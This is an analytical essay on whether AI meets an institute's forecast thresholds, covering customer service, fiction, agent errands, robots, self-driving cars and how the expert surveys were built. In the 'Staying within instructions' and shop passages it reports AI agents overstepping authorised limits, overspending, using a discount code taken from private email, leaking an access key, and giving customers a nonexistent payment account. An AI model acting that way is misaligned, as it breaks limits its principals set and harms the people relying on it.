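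In August 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a smaller cut of 45 customer service jobs, which it had planned after introducing an AI voice bot. It acknowledged that it still needed the roles. Both cases involve older systems, and companies may rehire because they misjudged demand as well as because the AI performed badly. The cases give reason to doubt early announcements of savings, but they can't show what the best AI of late 2026 could do.

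Whether AI reaches the slow scenario's threshold can depend on how a company counts resolved complaints. Suppose a chatbot closes 75 of 100 complaints without human help. A company that counts every closed chat as a success would report 75%. But if 15 of those 75 customers contact the company again about the same problem, the chatbot has resolved at most 60 complaints. If another ten give up without a solution, it has resolved only 50, which is no longer "most".

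AI with a high resolution rate may also replace fewer staff than the rate suggests. Suppose 80 of 100 complaints take a human agent four minutes each and the other 20 take 20 minutes each. If AI resolves all 80 easy complaints, agents still spend 400 of the original 720 minutes on the hard ones, so the company has automated 80% of complaints but saved only 44% of its agents' time. To replace nearly all of its staff, it needs AI that can handle disputed charges and unusual requests as well as password resets.

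AI has almost certainly reached cost parity for routine written enquiries. A six-minute chat with a human agent who earns $20 an hour costs $2 in wages. GPT-5 attempted GDPval's much longer office tasks for less than a dollar each, so a short chat should be cheaper. FRI's cost condition doesn't include losses such as a mistaken refund or a lost customer, though these could easily exceed what the chat saved.

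The slow scenario's reliability standard is plausible for companies whose customers mostly ask simple questions. The case for the moderate standard is weaker. A company would need to show that AI resolves difficult complaints as often as its human agents did, with no more repeat contacts or wrong refunds, and does so every time a customer brings the same problem. Klarna's figures cover repeat enquiries but don't separate easy complaints from hard ones.

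## Creativity and agency

FRI's reliability condition is hard to apply to creative work because a songwriter can throw away 50 bad songs and release one good one, whereas a customer service agent has to get nearly every case right because customers experience the failures. Quality is also hard to measure, since there is no correct answer to compare a song against.

### Blind comparisons

FRI's slow scenario requires a three-minute song that people would "blindly judge" to be as good as a major label's release. In a blind comparison, the judges don't know whether a person or an AI made each piece, so their opinion of AI can't affect their ratings.

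In the preprint of *Bot or not*, a Villanova University study, 1,498 adults each read a story by a person or an AI. The researchers told half of them that a human had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had. Readers rated the AI's story as better and more absorbing, but they gave higher ratings when they believed the author was human. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports the same pattern in the published version, which had nearly 2,000 participants.

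Another group of about 900 people had to guess who wrote the texts they read. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), they were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in another. The first result is worse than chance, which suggests that readers shared a mistaken idea of what AI writing looks like. People who said they had a literary background were less accurate.

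If people can't tell whether a person or an AI made a work, that doesn't show that the AI's work is as good as a person's. A listener may be unable to tell whether a dull song came from a person or a machine. The music streaming service Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries couldn't tell AI music from human music. According to Oman Observer's *Humans can no longer tell AI music from the real thing* (2025), the polling firm Ipsos had played them two AI clips and one human clip.

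The 97% figure is strange because it means only 3% of listeners succeeded, fewer than would have by guessing. Picking the human clip at random would be right a third of the time, and tossing a coin for each clip would get all three right 12.5% of the time. Either many listeners were confidently wrong, or the survey counted answers such as "don't know" as failures.

The survey is also weak evidence about FRI's threshold, because the human clip came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), whereas FRI's standard is a song that a major label released around 2025. A direct test would have listeners rate complete AI songs against a sample of such releases. AI may well pass it, since DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025) reports that some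 of the most-streamed artists on Spotify are AI projects, though popularity also depends on promotion.

In the same survey, 40% said they would skip AI songs entirely, according to The Star's *Are you listening to bots?* (2025). The word "blindly" in FRI's threshold excludes such preferences about who made the music, although they would affect what a label could sell.

When people judge creative work, the results depend on which works they are shown. Karger and colleagues asked their respondents about an October 2024 test in which 11,000 people tried to distinguish AI pictures from human art. The median participant got 60% right. But the organisers had chosen the 50 pictures for their quality and lack of obvious clues, so the result doesn't show how well people can identify typical AI pictures.

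Selection can be fair, since record labels also release only some of what musicians record. An AI song picked from 500 can reasonably be compared with a single that a label picked from 500 demos, but not with a jingle that a composer wrote to order.

### Short literary prose

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested AI against 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. They paid the writers $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of a famous author. The AI models received the same brief, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt.

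In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from the brief alone. In the second, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers then chose between human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

| Share of comparisons the AI won | AI with the brief only | AI trained on the author's books |
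|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, expert readers | 27% | 58% |
| Writing quality, general readers | 57% | 70% |
| Closeness to the author's style, expert readers | 29% | 74% |
| Closeness to the author's style, general readers | 51% | 80% |

The paper emphasises odds ratios, which make these preferences look larger than percentages do. For example, its odds ratio of 8.16 for the experts' preference for the trained AI's style is the AI's odds of winning (74 to 26) divided by the human's (26 to 74), which is the same as squaring the AI's odds. The table's percentages for the untrained AI come from reversing that calculation.

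General readers preferred the untrained AI's writing to that of human writers, but experts strongly preferred the human writing. The general readers also agreed with each other barely more often than chance would predict, so their 57% preference for the AI is an average of very different tastes. They seem suitable judges of a "respectable" short story, but a prize-winning novel needs judges who have read widely enough to recognise one.

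Each model wrote only one excerpt, so picking the best of several attempts doesn't explain the trained AI's success. The AI won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, and its lead was statistically clear for 21.

But the brief supplied the events and the training supplied the voice, whereas a novelist has to invent both. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, bears more directly on invention. It found no significant difference between the creative performance of AI and people, a result that Karger and colleagues also used in their quiz. On average, people scored 0.05 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, a random AI idea would beat a random human one about 49% of the time.

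The same meta-analysis found that people who worked with AI produced ideas that were much less varied, by 0.86 standard deviations. Comparing stories two at a time can't reveal this loss of variety. If 100 people ask an AI for a ghost story and 40 of the stories end with the same twist, each of those 40 could win its comparison, but a magazine would want only one of them.

Other tests with short texts also favour AI. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence asked readers to rate eight stories of about 350 words, and PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that they preferred the AI-written ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54% preferred AI. These results make it likely that AI has reached the slow scenario's standard for short stories, at least very short ones.

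### Full-length novels

In the moderate scenario, AI writes 100,000-word novels that a mainstream publisher would release after normal editing. These novels are more than 200 times as long as the excerpts in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues. In the University of Michigan's interview about that study, *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), the researcher is fairly confident that AI can keep up an author's style over a longer text, but thinks plot, pacing and consistency are a bigger challenge.

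AI can produce text as long as a novel. In *I asked AI to write a novel. It's not so bad*, Corn (2026) describes giving Claude a one-paragraph premise and receiving a fifteen-chapter novel a few minutes later. Corn knew that an AI had written the book, though, and "not so bad" is a lower standard than a publisher's.

Judging a whole novel takes hours, so researchers have people rate excerpts. For *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), people rated AI-written books averaging 49,000 words by reading five random passages from each. The books scored above 4 out of 5 for coherence and fluency, but the raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) used the same method for books in several languages and described their quality as adequate.

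Five passages can show whether the prose is readable, but they will almost never reveal a plot hole. Suppose a book has 100 scenes, and a character who dies in scene 30 appears alive in scene 80. A reader of five random scenes would read both scenes only about 0.2% of the time. Plot holes are one of the faults mentioned in FRI's slow scenario, so these ratings can't show that AI has moved beyond that scenario.

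One way to improve consistency is to make the AI plan first. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) summarised about 6,000 public-domain books by scene, then by chapter, then as a whole. They trained a model to work in the opposite direction, from a premise to a plan to the finished text. They report that it writes better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but still list consistency over a whole book as a challenge. They work for a company that develops such models. Their comparison with other AI models also doesn't show that a publisher would accept the book.

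Publishers have accepted books that were later suspected of AI use. The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* reports that Hachette discontinued the British edition of the horror novel *Shy Girl* and cancelled the American one. Substack's *An author’s $2 million book deal was pulled over suspected AI use* discusses a crime novel that agents withdrew after a 14-way auction. Both novelists deny using AI, so neither case is good evidence that AI can write a publishable novel.

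If a publisher accepted an AI's novel on its merits and cancelled it only after learning that an AI wrote it, the novel would still meet FRI's threshold, because the cancellation would reflect adoption rather than capability.

### Discarded drafts

A novelist's "reliability" could mean the share of drafts that are good enough, or the share of commissions that end with a good book. The same AI can fail the first standard and meet the second, because it can write many drafts for each commission at little cost.

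AI Central's *I Let AI Write Three Complete Novels While I Slept* (2026) describes an automated process that outlined, drafted, criticised and rewrote each chapter of three detective novels. Each book cost about $20 in model fees. By comparison, Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that their human writers would charge $25,000 for a 100,000-word manuscript. The early chapters of the AI-written novels had a muddled point of view and needed further work.

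Suppose an AI draft costs $20 and an editor who earns $40 an hour reads 250 words a minute. Reading a 100,000-word draft then costs about $267. The table shows the average cost of one publishable novel if the editor reads each draft in full until one is good enough.

| Share of drafts that are publishable | Computing only | Computing and reading |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $40 | $573 |
| 10% | $200 | $2,867 |
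| 1% | $2,000 | $28,667 |

An AI that writes a publishable draft 1% of the time is far less reliable than a professional if every draft counts. But if only the finished commission counts, it could write 300 drafts and have a 95% chance that at least one was publishable. The computing would cost $6,000, so the AI could meet both of FRI's conditions, as long as it could pick out a publishable draft itself. Paying an editor to read all 300 would cost another $80,000, which FRI's cost condition leaves out.

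Counting commissions seems fairer, since nobody counts a human novelist's abandoned drafts. But then the AI also has to choose the best draft, which may be difficult. In LitReview Arena, the study of literature reviews, an AI judge strongly preferred AI drafts that experts had ranked below human ones.

Choosing a good song is much easier than choosing a good novel. An editor could listen to 100 three-minute songs in five hours, for $200. Even a very erratic AI could therefore be a cheap source of good songs well before it was a cheap source of good novels.

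### One-hour errands

Mistakes matter more when AI acts for someone than when it does creative work, because an assistant can't undo a payment to the wrong person. In the slow scenario, AI does well-defined errands of up to an hour as well as a competent human assistant.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the company's guide, working out the right amount from disorganized receipts, checking bank and email records, and finding the employee's details in an earlier claim. A new email changes the task while the agent is working, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

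A program checks the final result against an average of about 27 requirements per task. Each task gets a score s between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the benchmark, gives the two ways of combining the scores of N tasks:

partial score = 100 × (sum of all s) / N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

An agent that met 26 of 27 equally weighted requirements on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a full completion rate of zero. If the requirement it missed was pressing "submit" on an employee's payment request, the employee would not receive the money.

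These are the best results for three models, with the cost per completed task that they imply:

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | $196 |

An assistant who earns $25 an hour would cost $40 for 1.6 hours of work. By that rough comparison, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 meet FRI's cost condition, but Opus 4.8 doesn't. All three cost far more than the assistant per completed task, unless the assistant also fails most of the time.

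Models did better on shorter tasks, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 still fully completed only 20% to 24% of those that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that analysis completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

These results don't settle whether AI has met the slow scenario's threshold, which covers only well-defined errands. OSWorld 2.0 deliberately hides information and changes some tasks midway. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks are much more straightforward and take about two minutes. The errands in FRI's scenario fall between the two benchmarks. The results are also from June 2026, and newer models may do considerably better.

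The agents usually failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work. They rarely failed because they couldn't operate the software. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

Two people completed each OSWorld 2.0 task to confirm that it was possible, and the designers removed tasks that weren't, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often professionals fail. The scores also may not reflect an assistant's usual work, because the designers and their trained annotators invented most of the tasks.

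### Holidays, projects and companies

For a family holiday, the slow scenario requires AI to make only the original bookings. In the moderate scenario, AI also has to repair the plan after a cancelled flight or a storm. Repairs are harder because some actions are irreversible. If the agent cancels the hotel before confirming a new flight, it may lose both. The closest evidence in OSWorld 2.0 comes from ten tasks where new information arrives midway. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both had partial scores of about 45% on these tasks, which is well short of dependable.

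The moderate scenario also includes projects that last several days and involve suppliers, budgets and unexpected problems. Running a small business is a useful test because mistakes accumulate. Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant activity, and rarely recovered.

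Anthropic tried something similar with real customers in 2025, when Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. Claude sold some goods below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to pay into an account that didn't exist.

The models in both tests are too old to show what AI can do now. But the tests measure whether a model can make a long series of decisions without a ruinous mistake, which separate errands can't. A shopkeeper who makes 50 good decisions and then gives away the stock has failed, so an average score for each decision would greatly overstate the shopkeeper's performance.

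In the rapid scenario, AI runs a publishing company and a film studio as well as "highly competent CEOs" would. Whether an AI can do this will be very hard to judge by December 2030. One bestseller can give a publisher a good year, so a good result may be due more to luck than to management. A panelist would need results from many companies over several years, and an AI that became good enough in 2029 wouldn't have had time to produce them.

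### Staying within instructions

In September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether such behaviour counts against a model's reliability.

The case for leaving it out is that ability and obedience are different. A model that oversteps may still be able to do the job, and a company's decision to withhold that model is a matter of adoption. Karger and colleagues ask about "avoiding obvious harms" in a separate question, which suggests the parity test may not cover it.

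But limits are usually part of the job. If a client asks for a holiday that costs no more than $4,000, an agent that spends $6,000 has failed, however good the holiday is. It has also failed if it stays within the budget by using a staff discount code it found in the client's private email. A human travel agent who did either would soon lose customers. Since FRI compares AI with professionals, it makes sense to count a violation as a failure if a competent professional would have understood and respected the limit.

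Counting violations of authority as failures can change whether an AI is rated more reliable than professionals. Suppose an AI finishes 97 of 100 projects but exceeds its authority in four of those 97, while professionals finish 95 and never exceed theirs. The AI is more reliable if every finished project counts as a success, but less reliable if the four violations count as failures, because its total falls to 93.

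Checking only whether the agent finished the task can miss these problems. OSWorld 2.0 includes separate checks for harmful side effects in some tasks. One agent uploaded a software project but exposed a secret access key in the process. Another noticed that a computer had about 398 megabytes free and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which left the computer with no storage. Neither mistake required breaking an explicit instruction, but a careful professional would have avoided both.

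The behaviour in OpenAI's tests could therefore count against GPT-6.1 Astra if the model also oversteps more often than professionals do on ordinary jobs. Safety tests often include temptations to overstep, so a model may do so much more often in them than in everyday work. A fair comparison would need to measure how often human assistants overstep when faced with the same temptations.

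## Robotics and self-driving vehicles

Robotics is the only one of FRI's five indicators that requires a physical machine, which can cost far more than the computing that controls it. The indicator also combines three very different kinds of work.

| Place | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | Making coffee and handling a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly, in consistent surroundings and with occasional guidance | The same chores in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people, without guidance | Making the local hot drink, doing the dishes and fixing plumbing in any home in the world, faster and more reliably than most people |
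| Factories | Specific, repetitive jobs that need precision but little adaptability | Changing between jobs without extensive reprogramming or new equipment | The full range of jobs, including those that need the most dexterity and judgment |
| Roads | Better self-driving cars, but none that can drive everywhere | Robo-taxis that can go anywhere a human driver can | Robo-taxis that are 99.9% safer than human-driven cars and can also go off-road |

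Some of these thresholds are closer than others. The slow scenario's example of factory work is handling silicon wafers in chip plants, which machines were already doing decades ago. No machine on sale comes close to being able to repair the plumbing in an arbitrary home.

### The hourly cost of a household robot

In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, at $20,000. The following assumptions turn that price into an hourly cost:

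- The robot lasts five years and needs $2,000 of repairs a year.
- Each day it does chores that would take a cleaner two hours, which adds up to 3,650 hours of a cleaner's work over its life.
- It works at a third of a cleaner's speed, so it runs for six hours a day.
- Computing costs $0.50 for each hour it runs.
- A remote worker who earns $20 an hour controls it for 10% of that time.

| Cost | Per hour of a cleaner's work |
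|---|---|
| Buying the robot | $5.48 |
| Repairs | $2.74 |
| Computing | $1.50 |
| Remote help | $6.00 |
| Total | $15.72 |

A cleaner in the United States earns about $17 an hour, so this robot would be slightly cheaper. But FRI's test would compare only the $1.50 of computing with the cleaner's wage. A $200,000 robot would therefore also pass, even though using it for an hour's worth of a cleaner's work would cost about $65.

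The total rises to about $19 if the robot lasts three years, to about $24 if the household has only one hour of chores a day, and to about $70 if someone has to control the robot all the time.

The robot's slowness raises the total cost less than one might expect, because a robot that would otherwise stand idle costs the same to own whether it takes two hours or six to do the chores. If it worked as fast as a human cleaner, computing and remote help would cost a third as much, and the total would be $10.72.

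A household that pays a cleaner for two hours a week spends about $1,770 a year. The robot's price and repairs come to $6,000 a year, so it would be worth the money only if the household valued the extra chores it did at about $4,230 a year or more.

Remote help also affects whether the robot meets FRI's thresholds. Help from a remote worker who takes over 10% of the time might count as the "occasional human guidance" in the slow scenario. But the robot would fail the moderate threshold, even if the help were cheap and the owner never noticed it.

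### FRI's question about five chores

Karger and colleagues asked a separate question about one robot that can do at least four of five chores. This question is more precise than the scenarios because it requires the robot to succeed in more than 99% of attempts.

That reliability is very demanding because chores have many steps. The laundry task runs "from hamper to wardrobe", so the robot has to sort, load, unload, dry, fold and put away every item. Suppose a chore has 50 steps, each with the same independent chance of success, and one failed step ruins the whole chore. To succeed 99% of the time, the robot needs a success rate per step of:

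0.99^(1/50) ≈ 0.9998, or 99.98%

| Success rate per step | Success rate for 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% |
| 99.98% | 99.0% |

A robot that can correct its mistakes doesn't need to move as precisely. If it fumbles 1% of steps but recovers from 98% of those fumbles, only 0.02% of steps end in failure. It can recover from dropping a sock, but not from mistakes it can't undo, such as breaking a wine glass.

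The question is easier than the scenarios in other ways. It sets no limit on the robot's price, and it doesn't require the robot to work in every American home. The robot can also skip the hardest chore, which might be cooking. A robot could meet the question's criteria but fall short of the moderate scenario because it couldn't work in an unusual kitchen. The reverse is also possible, since the moderate scenario requires the robot only to make coffee and do the dishes.

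The average economist in the survey put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61.4%, but that isn't a forecast about robots alone, because the panel will judge all five indicators together.

### Household robots in tests and on sale

Simulated homes provide the most controlled comparison. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, run by a team led from Stanford University, tested robots on 50 simulated household tasks and supplied 10,000 demonstrations by human operators. The winning team scored 26%, which includes credit for partly finished tasks, so its robot fully completed a smaller share. The robot had trained on demonstrations of the same tasks, which makes the result more discouraging. But entrants had only a few months to prepare, and the result is from late 2025.

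In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, a model that controls a wheeled robot with two arms, and tested it in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robot put dishes in sinks and clothes in laundry baskets. After training on data from about 100 locations, the model performed nearly as well in new homes as a version trained in those homes. This is good evidence that robots can cope with unfamiliar rooms, but weak evidence about reliability, because the researchers scored partial progress and acknowledged that the robot still made mistakes in planning and movement.

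Physical Intelligence trained a newer model on the model's own attempts and on human corrections. In November 2025, the company reported that this training had roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso. That is a large improvement, but a robot that failed 10% of the time would need more than three such halvings to fail only 1% of the time.

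A single demonstration video can show that a task is possible, but not how reliably a robot can do it. In January 2026, the company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in about four minutes without human help, which Figure counted as 61 separate actions. To complete a sequence of that length 99% of the time, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.98% per action. One video can't establish that rate, and Figure also chose the kitchen and which attempt to publish.

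An independent test of NEO, a home robot 1X had put on sale, was much less impressive. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried it in October 2025, before deliveries began. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a drink from a nearby fridge and about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A human operator controlled it throughout the tasks she saw, which shows why a forecaster should ask who was controlling a robot before counting its chores as an AI capability. 1X planned to have the robot do more by itself as it collected data from homes, so the test doesn't show what NEO's software could do a year later.

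These results make the slow scenario's household threshold plausible, but they fall well short of the moderate scenario's. None of them measures success over hundreds of complete chores in ordinary homes, which would be needed to answer the 99% question.

### Robots in factories

Factories suit robots better than homes do because engineers can arrange the work around the machine. Companies installed about 542,000 industrial robots worldwide in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most repeat a fixed set of movements, which is enough for the slow scenario.

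The moderate scenario requires robots that can change jobs easily, and humanoid robots are one attempt to build them. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent 11 months loading sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. They had run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. The target was to place over 99% of parts correctly in each shift.

At 72 parts an hour, a robot with a 1% failure rate misplaces a part about every 83 minutes. If a worker has to reset the robot each time, one person could supervise several robots but couldn't leave them alone for a shift. The robots also did the same job throughout, so even a perfect record would have met only the slow threshold.

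Speed is another obstacle. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech told the Financial Times in early 2026 that its humanoids were 30% to 50% as productive as people, and only at certain jobs, such as stacking boxes. A factory can accept a slow robot that works extra shifts, unless it holds up an assembly line.

### Level 4 and Level 5

The road thresholds use a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards organisation. A Level 4 car does all the driving within set limits, such as a mapped city or fair weather, and can bring itself to a safe stop without a human taking over. A Level 5 car has no such limits, although the definition Karger and colleagues gave respondents covers only the car's own "region of the world" and excepts conditions in which a human couldn't drive either, such as a white-out snowstorm.

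The levels describe where a car can drive itself, not how safely it drives. A taxi that never crashed but could drive only in 100 cities would be Level 4. A car that could drive on any road could be Level 5 even if it crashed more often than people do, though it would then fail FRI's reliability condition.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs a Level 4 taxi service with no one in the driver's seat. Its cars operate only in areas that Waymo has mapped and approved. The cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and cars blocked the streets.

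Remote assistance for self-driving cars is normally cheap. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. At $20 an hour each, the assistants would cost about $0.47 per car per hour if every car were in use. They respond to requests from the car's software but don't steer the car. At the same wage, a household robot that needs a remote operator for 10% of its running time would cost about four times as much per hour to assist.

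A company can build a large business without reaching Level 5. The median expert surveyed by Murphy and colleagues expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030. Ride-hailing trips are concentrated in cities, so Level 4 taxis could provide that entire 20%. The forecast could therefore come true even in the slow scenario.

### Waymo's crash record

The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers driving without a human behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from reports that US regulators require, and estimated the human crash rate from police records and mileage data for the same places, with similar vehicles and types of road.

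Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections:

| Intersection crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment | 91% | 76% to 98% |

Across all types of crash, suspected serious injuries fell by 85%. The researchers work for Waymo, so readers have reason to want outside checks, although the crash reports are public. Crash data for human drivers are also incomplete because people don't report every minor collision to the police.

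Insurance records show a similar result. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covers 25.3 million miles. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo had 88% fewer liability claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Liability claims mostly exclude crashes that were someone else's fault, such as when another driver hits a taxi from behind.

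This is strong evidence that Waymo's service is safer than average human driving where it operates. FRI's reliability condition would normally compare it with professional drivers, who may be safer than the average motorist. The evidence also doesn't cover snowbound mountain roads, where Waymo's cars haven't driven enough to have a safety record.

### Confirming that a car is 99.9% safer

In the rapid scenario, robo-taxis are "99.9% safer" than human-driven cars, but it is unclear from the text whether that refers to deaths, injuries or all crashes. A 99.9% reduction in deaths would be extremely hard to confirm. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so the reduced rate would be one death in about 83 billion miles.

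Even a fleet with no deaths would need a very long record. If deaths occur independently at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−rm)

Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than r requires this chance to fall to 5%, which happens when rm is about 3. The fleet would have to drive three times 83 billion miles, or about 250 billion, without a death. A fleet of 100,000 taxis that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 50 years to do this. If one death occurred, the fleet would need to drive about 395 billion miles in total. Showing that the taxis are no more deadly than human drivers would take only 250 million miles without a death.

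Injuries are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. If human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, taxis that were 99.9% safer would have one per 250 million miles. Confirming that would take about 750 million miles without an injury crash.

Showing that a fleet is not 99.9% safer than human drivers takes much less driving than showing that it is. Over 56.7 million miles, human drivers would have about 227 injury crashes. A fleet that was 99.9% safer would average 0.23, with only about a 2% chance of two or more. Waymo had far more than two injury crashes over that distance, so its cars were not 99.9% safer by this measure, despite their excellent record.

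The taxi may also be unable to prevent some crashes. If human drivers of other vehicles cause five of every 100 crashes in ways that no taxi could avoid, even a perfect taxi would reduce crashes by only 95%. Counting only crashes that are the taxi's fault would remove this limit. Otherwise, the taxis could become 99.9% safer only if most other cars also drove themselves, so meeting the threshold would depend on adoption.

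## How the experts were asked, and what their percentages mean

Experts have judged FRI's scenarios in two main surveys, LEAP and the economics survey by Karger and colleagues. Both produced three percentages that add up to 100, but they mean different things. LEAP's respondents forecast how a panel would divide its votes among the scenarios in 2030. Respondents to the economics survey gave the probability that each scenario would get the most votes.

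### Who answered

LEAP surveys the same people every month. FRI looked for prominent experts policymakers were likely to consult: highly cited computer scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy specialists. Of the 76 industry members who completed the first three waves, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. The first three waves had 18 questions in total, an average of six per survey, so that expert had about seven minutes to read each question, make a forecast and write an explanation. The scenario question is three and a half pages long.

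The economics survey took eight hours on average.

| Group | Invited | Completed | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, AI industry staff and AI policy specialists | 4,866 | 147 | $100 an hour, for five to ten hours |
| Superforecasters | 54 | 38 | $60 an hour, for five to ten hours |
| General public | 1,395 | 401 | $30, later $40 |

The eight-hour average probably describes the experts, because a member of the public who took that long would have earned at most $5 an hour. The researchers also promised prizes of $100 to $500 for the best explanations rather than the most accurate forecasts. They removed 26 experts who turned out not to meet the criteria, leaving 69 economists and 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy).

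Only 3% of the invited experts finished the survey. The economists who did were less experienced than those invited (26% had more than 20 years' experience, compared with 57%), and a larger share were European. Karger and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to the kinds of economists who were underrepresented, so one economist's answer could count about 13 times as much as another's.

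The weights had little effect on the results, but they correct only for experience and location, not for views on AI. An economist who expects AI to matter a great deal has more reason to spend a working day forecasting its effects than one who expects little from it. The researchers didn't weight the other groups, so those averages describe only the people who answered.

The researchers also checked everyone's answers for contradictions. If someone forecasts economic growth of 2%, 3% and 4% in the three scenarios, their overall forecast can't be 5%, because it has to lie between the lowest and highest. They contacted experts and superforecasters whose answers looked inconsistent and let them make changes, but they didn't contact the public. If this kind of contradiction remained, they dropped the person's forecasts for that outcome but kept their scenario probabilities.

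Another check compared each person's overall forecast with the average implied by their scenario probabilities. This could have caught people who misunderstood the scenario question, but the published rule flags an answer only if the gap is more than five times the overall forecast. Someone who forecast 2.5% growth would pass unless their scenarios implied growth above 15% or below −10%.

### Vote shares and probabilities

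LEAP asked what percent of its panelists will, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. The economics survey asked respondents to imagine a similar panel and give the probability that each scenario would be "the most commonly selected option".

Suppose Alice is certain that 30% of the panel will choose slow, 48% moderate and 22% rapid. For rapid, she should answer 22% in LEAP. In the economics survey she should answer 0%, because she is sure that moderate will be the most common choice.

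Two other forecasters, Ben and Carla, would give the same answers as Alice in LEAP, but different answers in the economics survey:

| Forecaster | What they expect | Slow wins | Moderate wins | Rapid wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | A 30–48–22 split, for certain | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ben | A divided panel, with a majority for the scenario that best fits the facts | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Carla | A unanimous panel, but she doesn't know which scenario it will choose | 30% | 48% | 22% |

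Ben expects the panel to split 75–20–5 if progress is slow, 20–60–20 if it is moderate, and 10–20–70 if it is rapid. To forecast the vote share for rapid, he multiplies its share in each case by the probability of that case, and adds the results:

0.2 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% + 0.1 × 70% = 22%

So someone who forecasts a 22% vote share for rapid could think rapid has a 22% chance of winning, a 10% chance or none. The two surveys' answers are sure to match only for someone who, like Carla, expects the panel to be unanimous. Anyone who expects disagreement could give matching answers only by coincidence.

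The panelists in 2030 seem unlikely to be unanimous. Some of LEAP's respondents thought in 2025 that the slow scenario had already arrived, and the panelists will also have to decide how to weigh good software against clumsy robots.

### The criticism and FRI's correction

FRI originally reported LEAP's vote shares as probabilities. In its November 2025 report, FRI wrote that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. Later that month, the critic who had objected to the lowest scenario added this problem to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. The critic pointed out that if an election model predicts a candidate will get 55% of the vote, that doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

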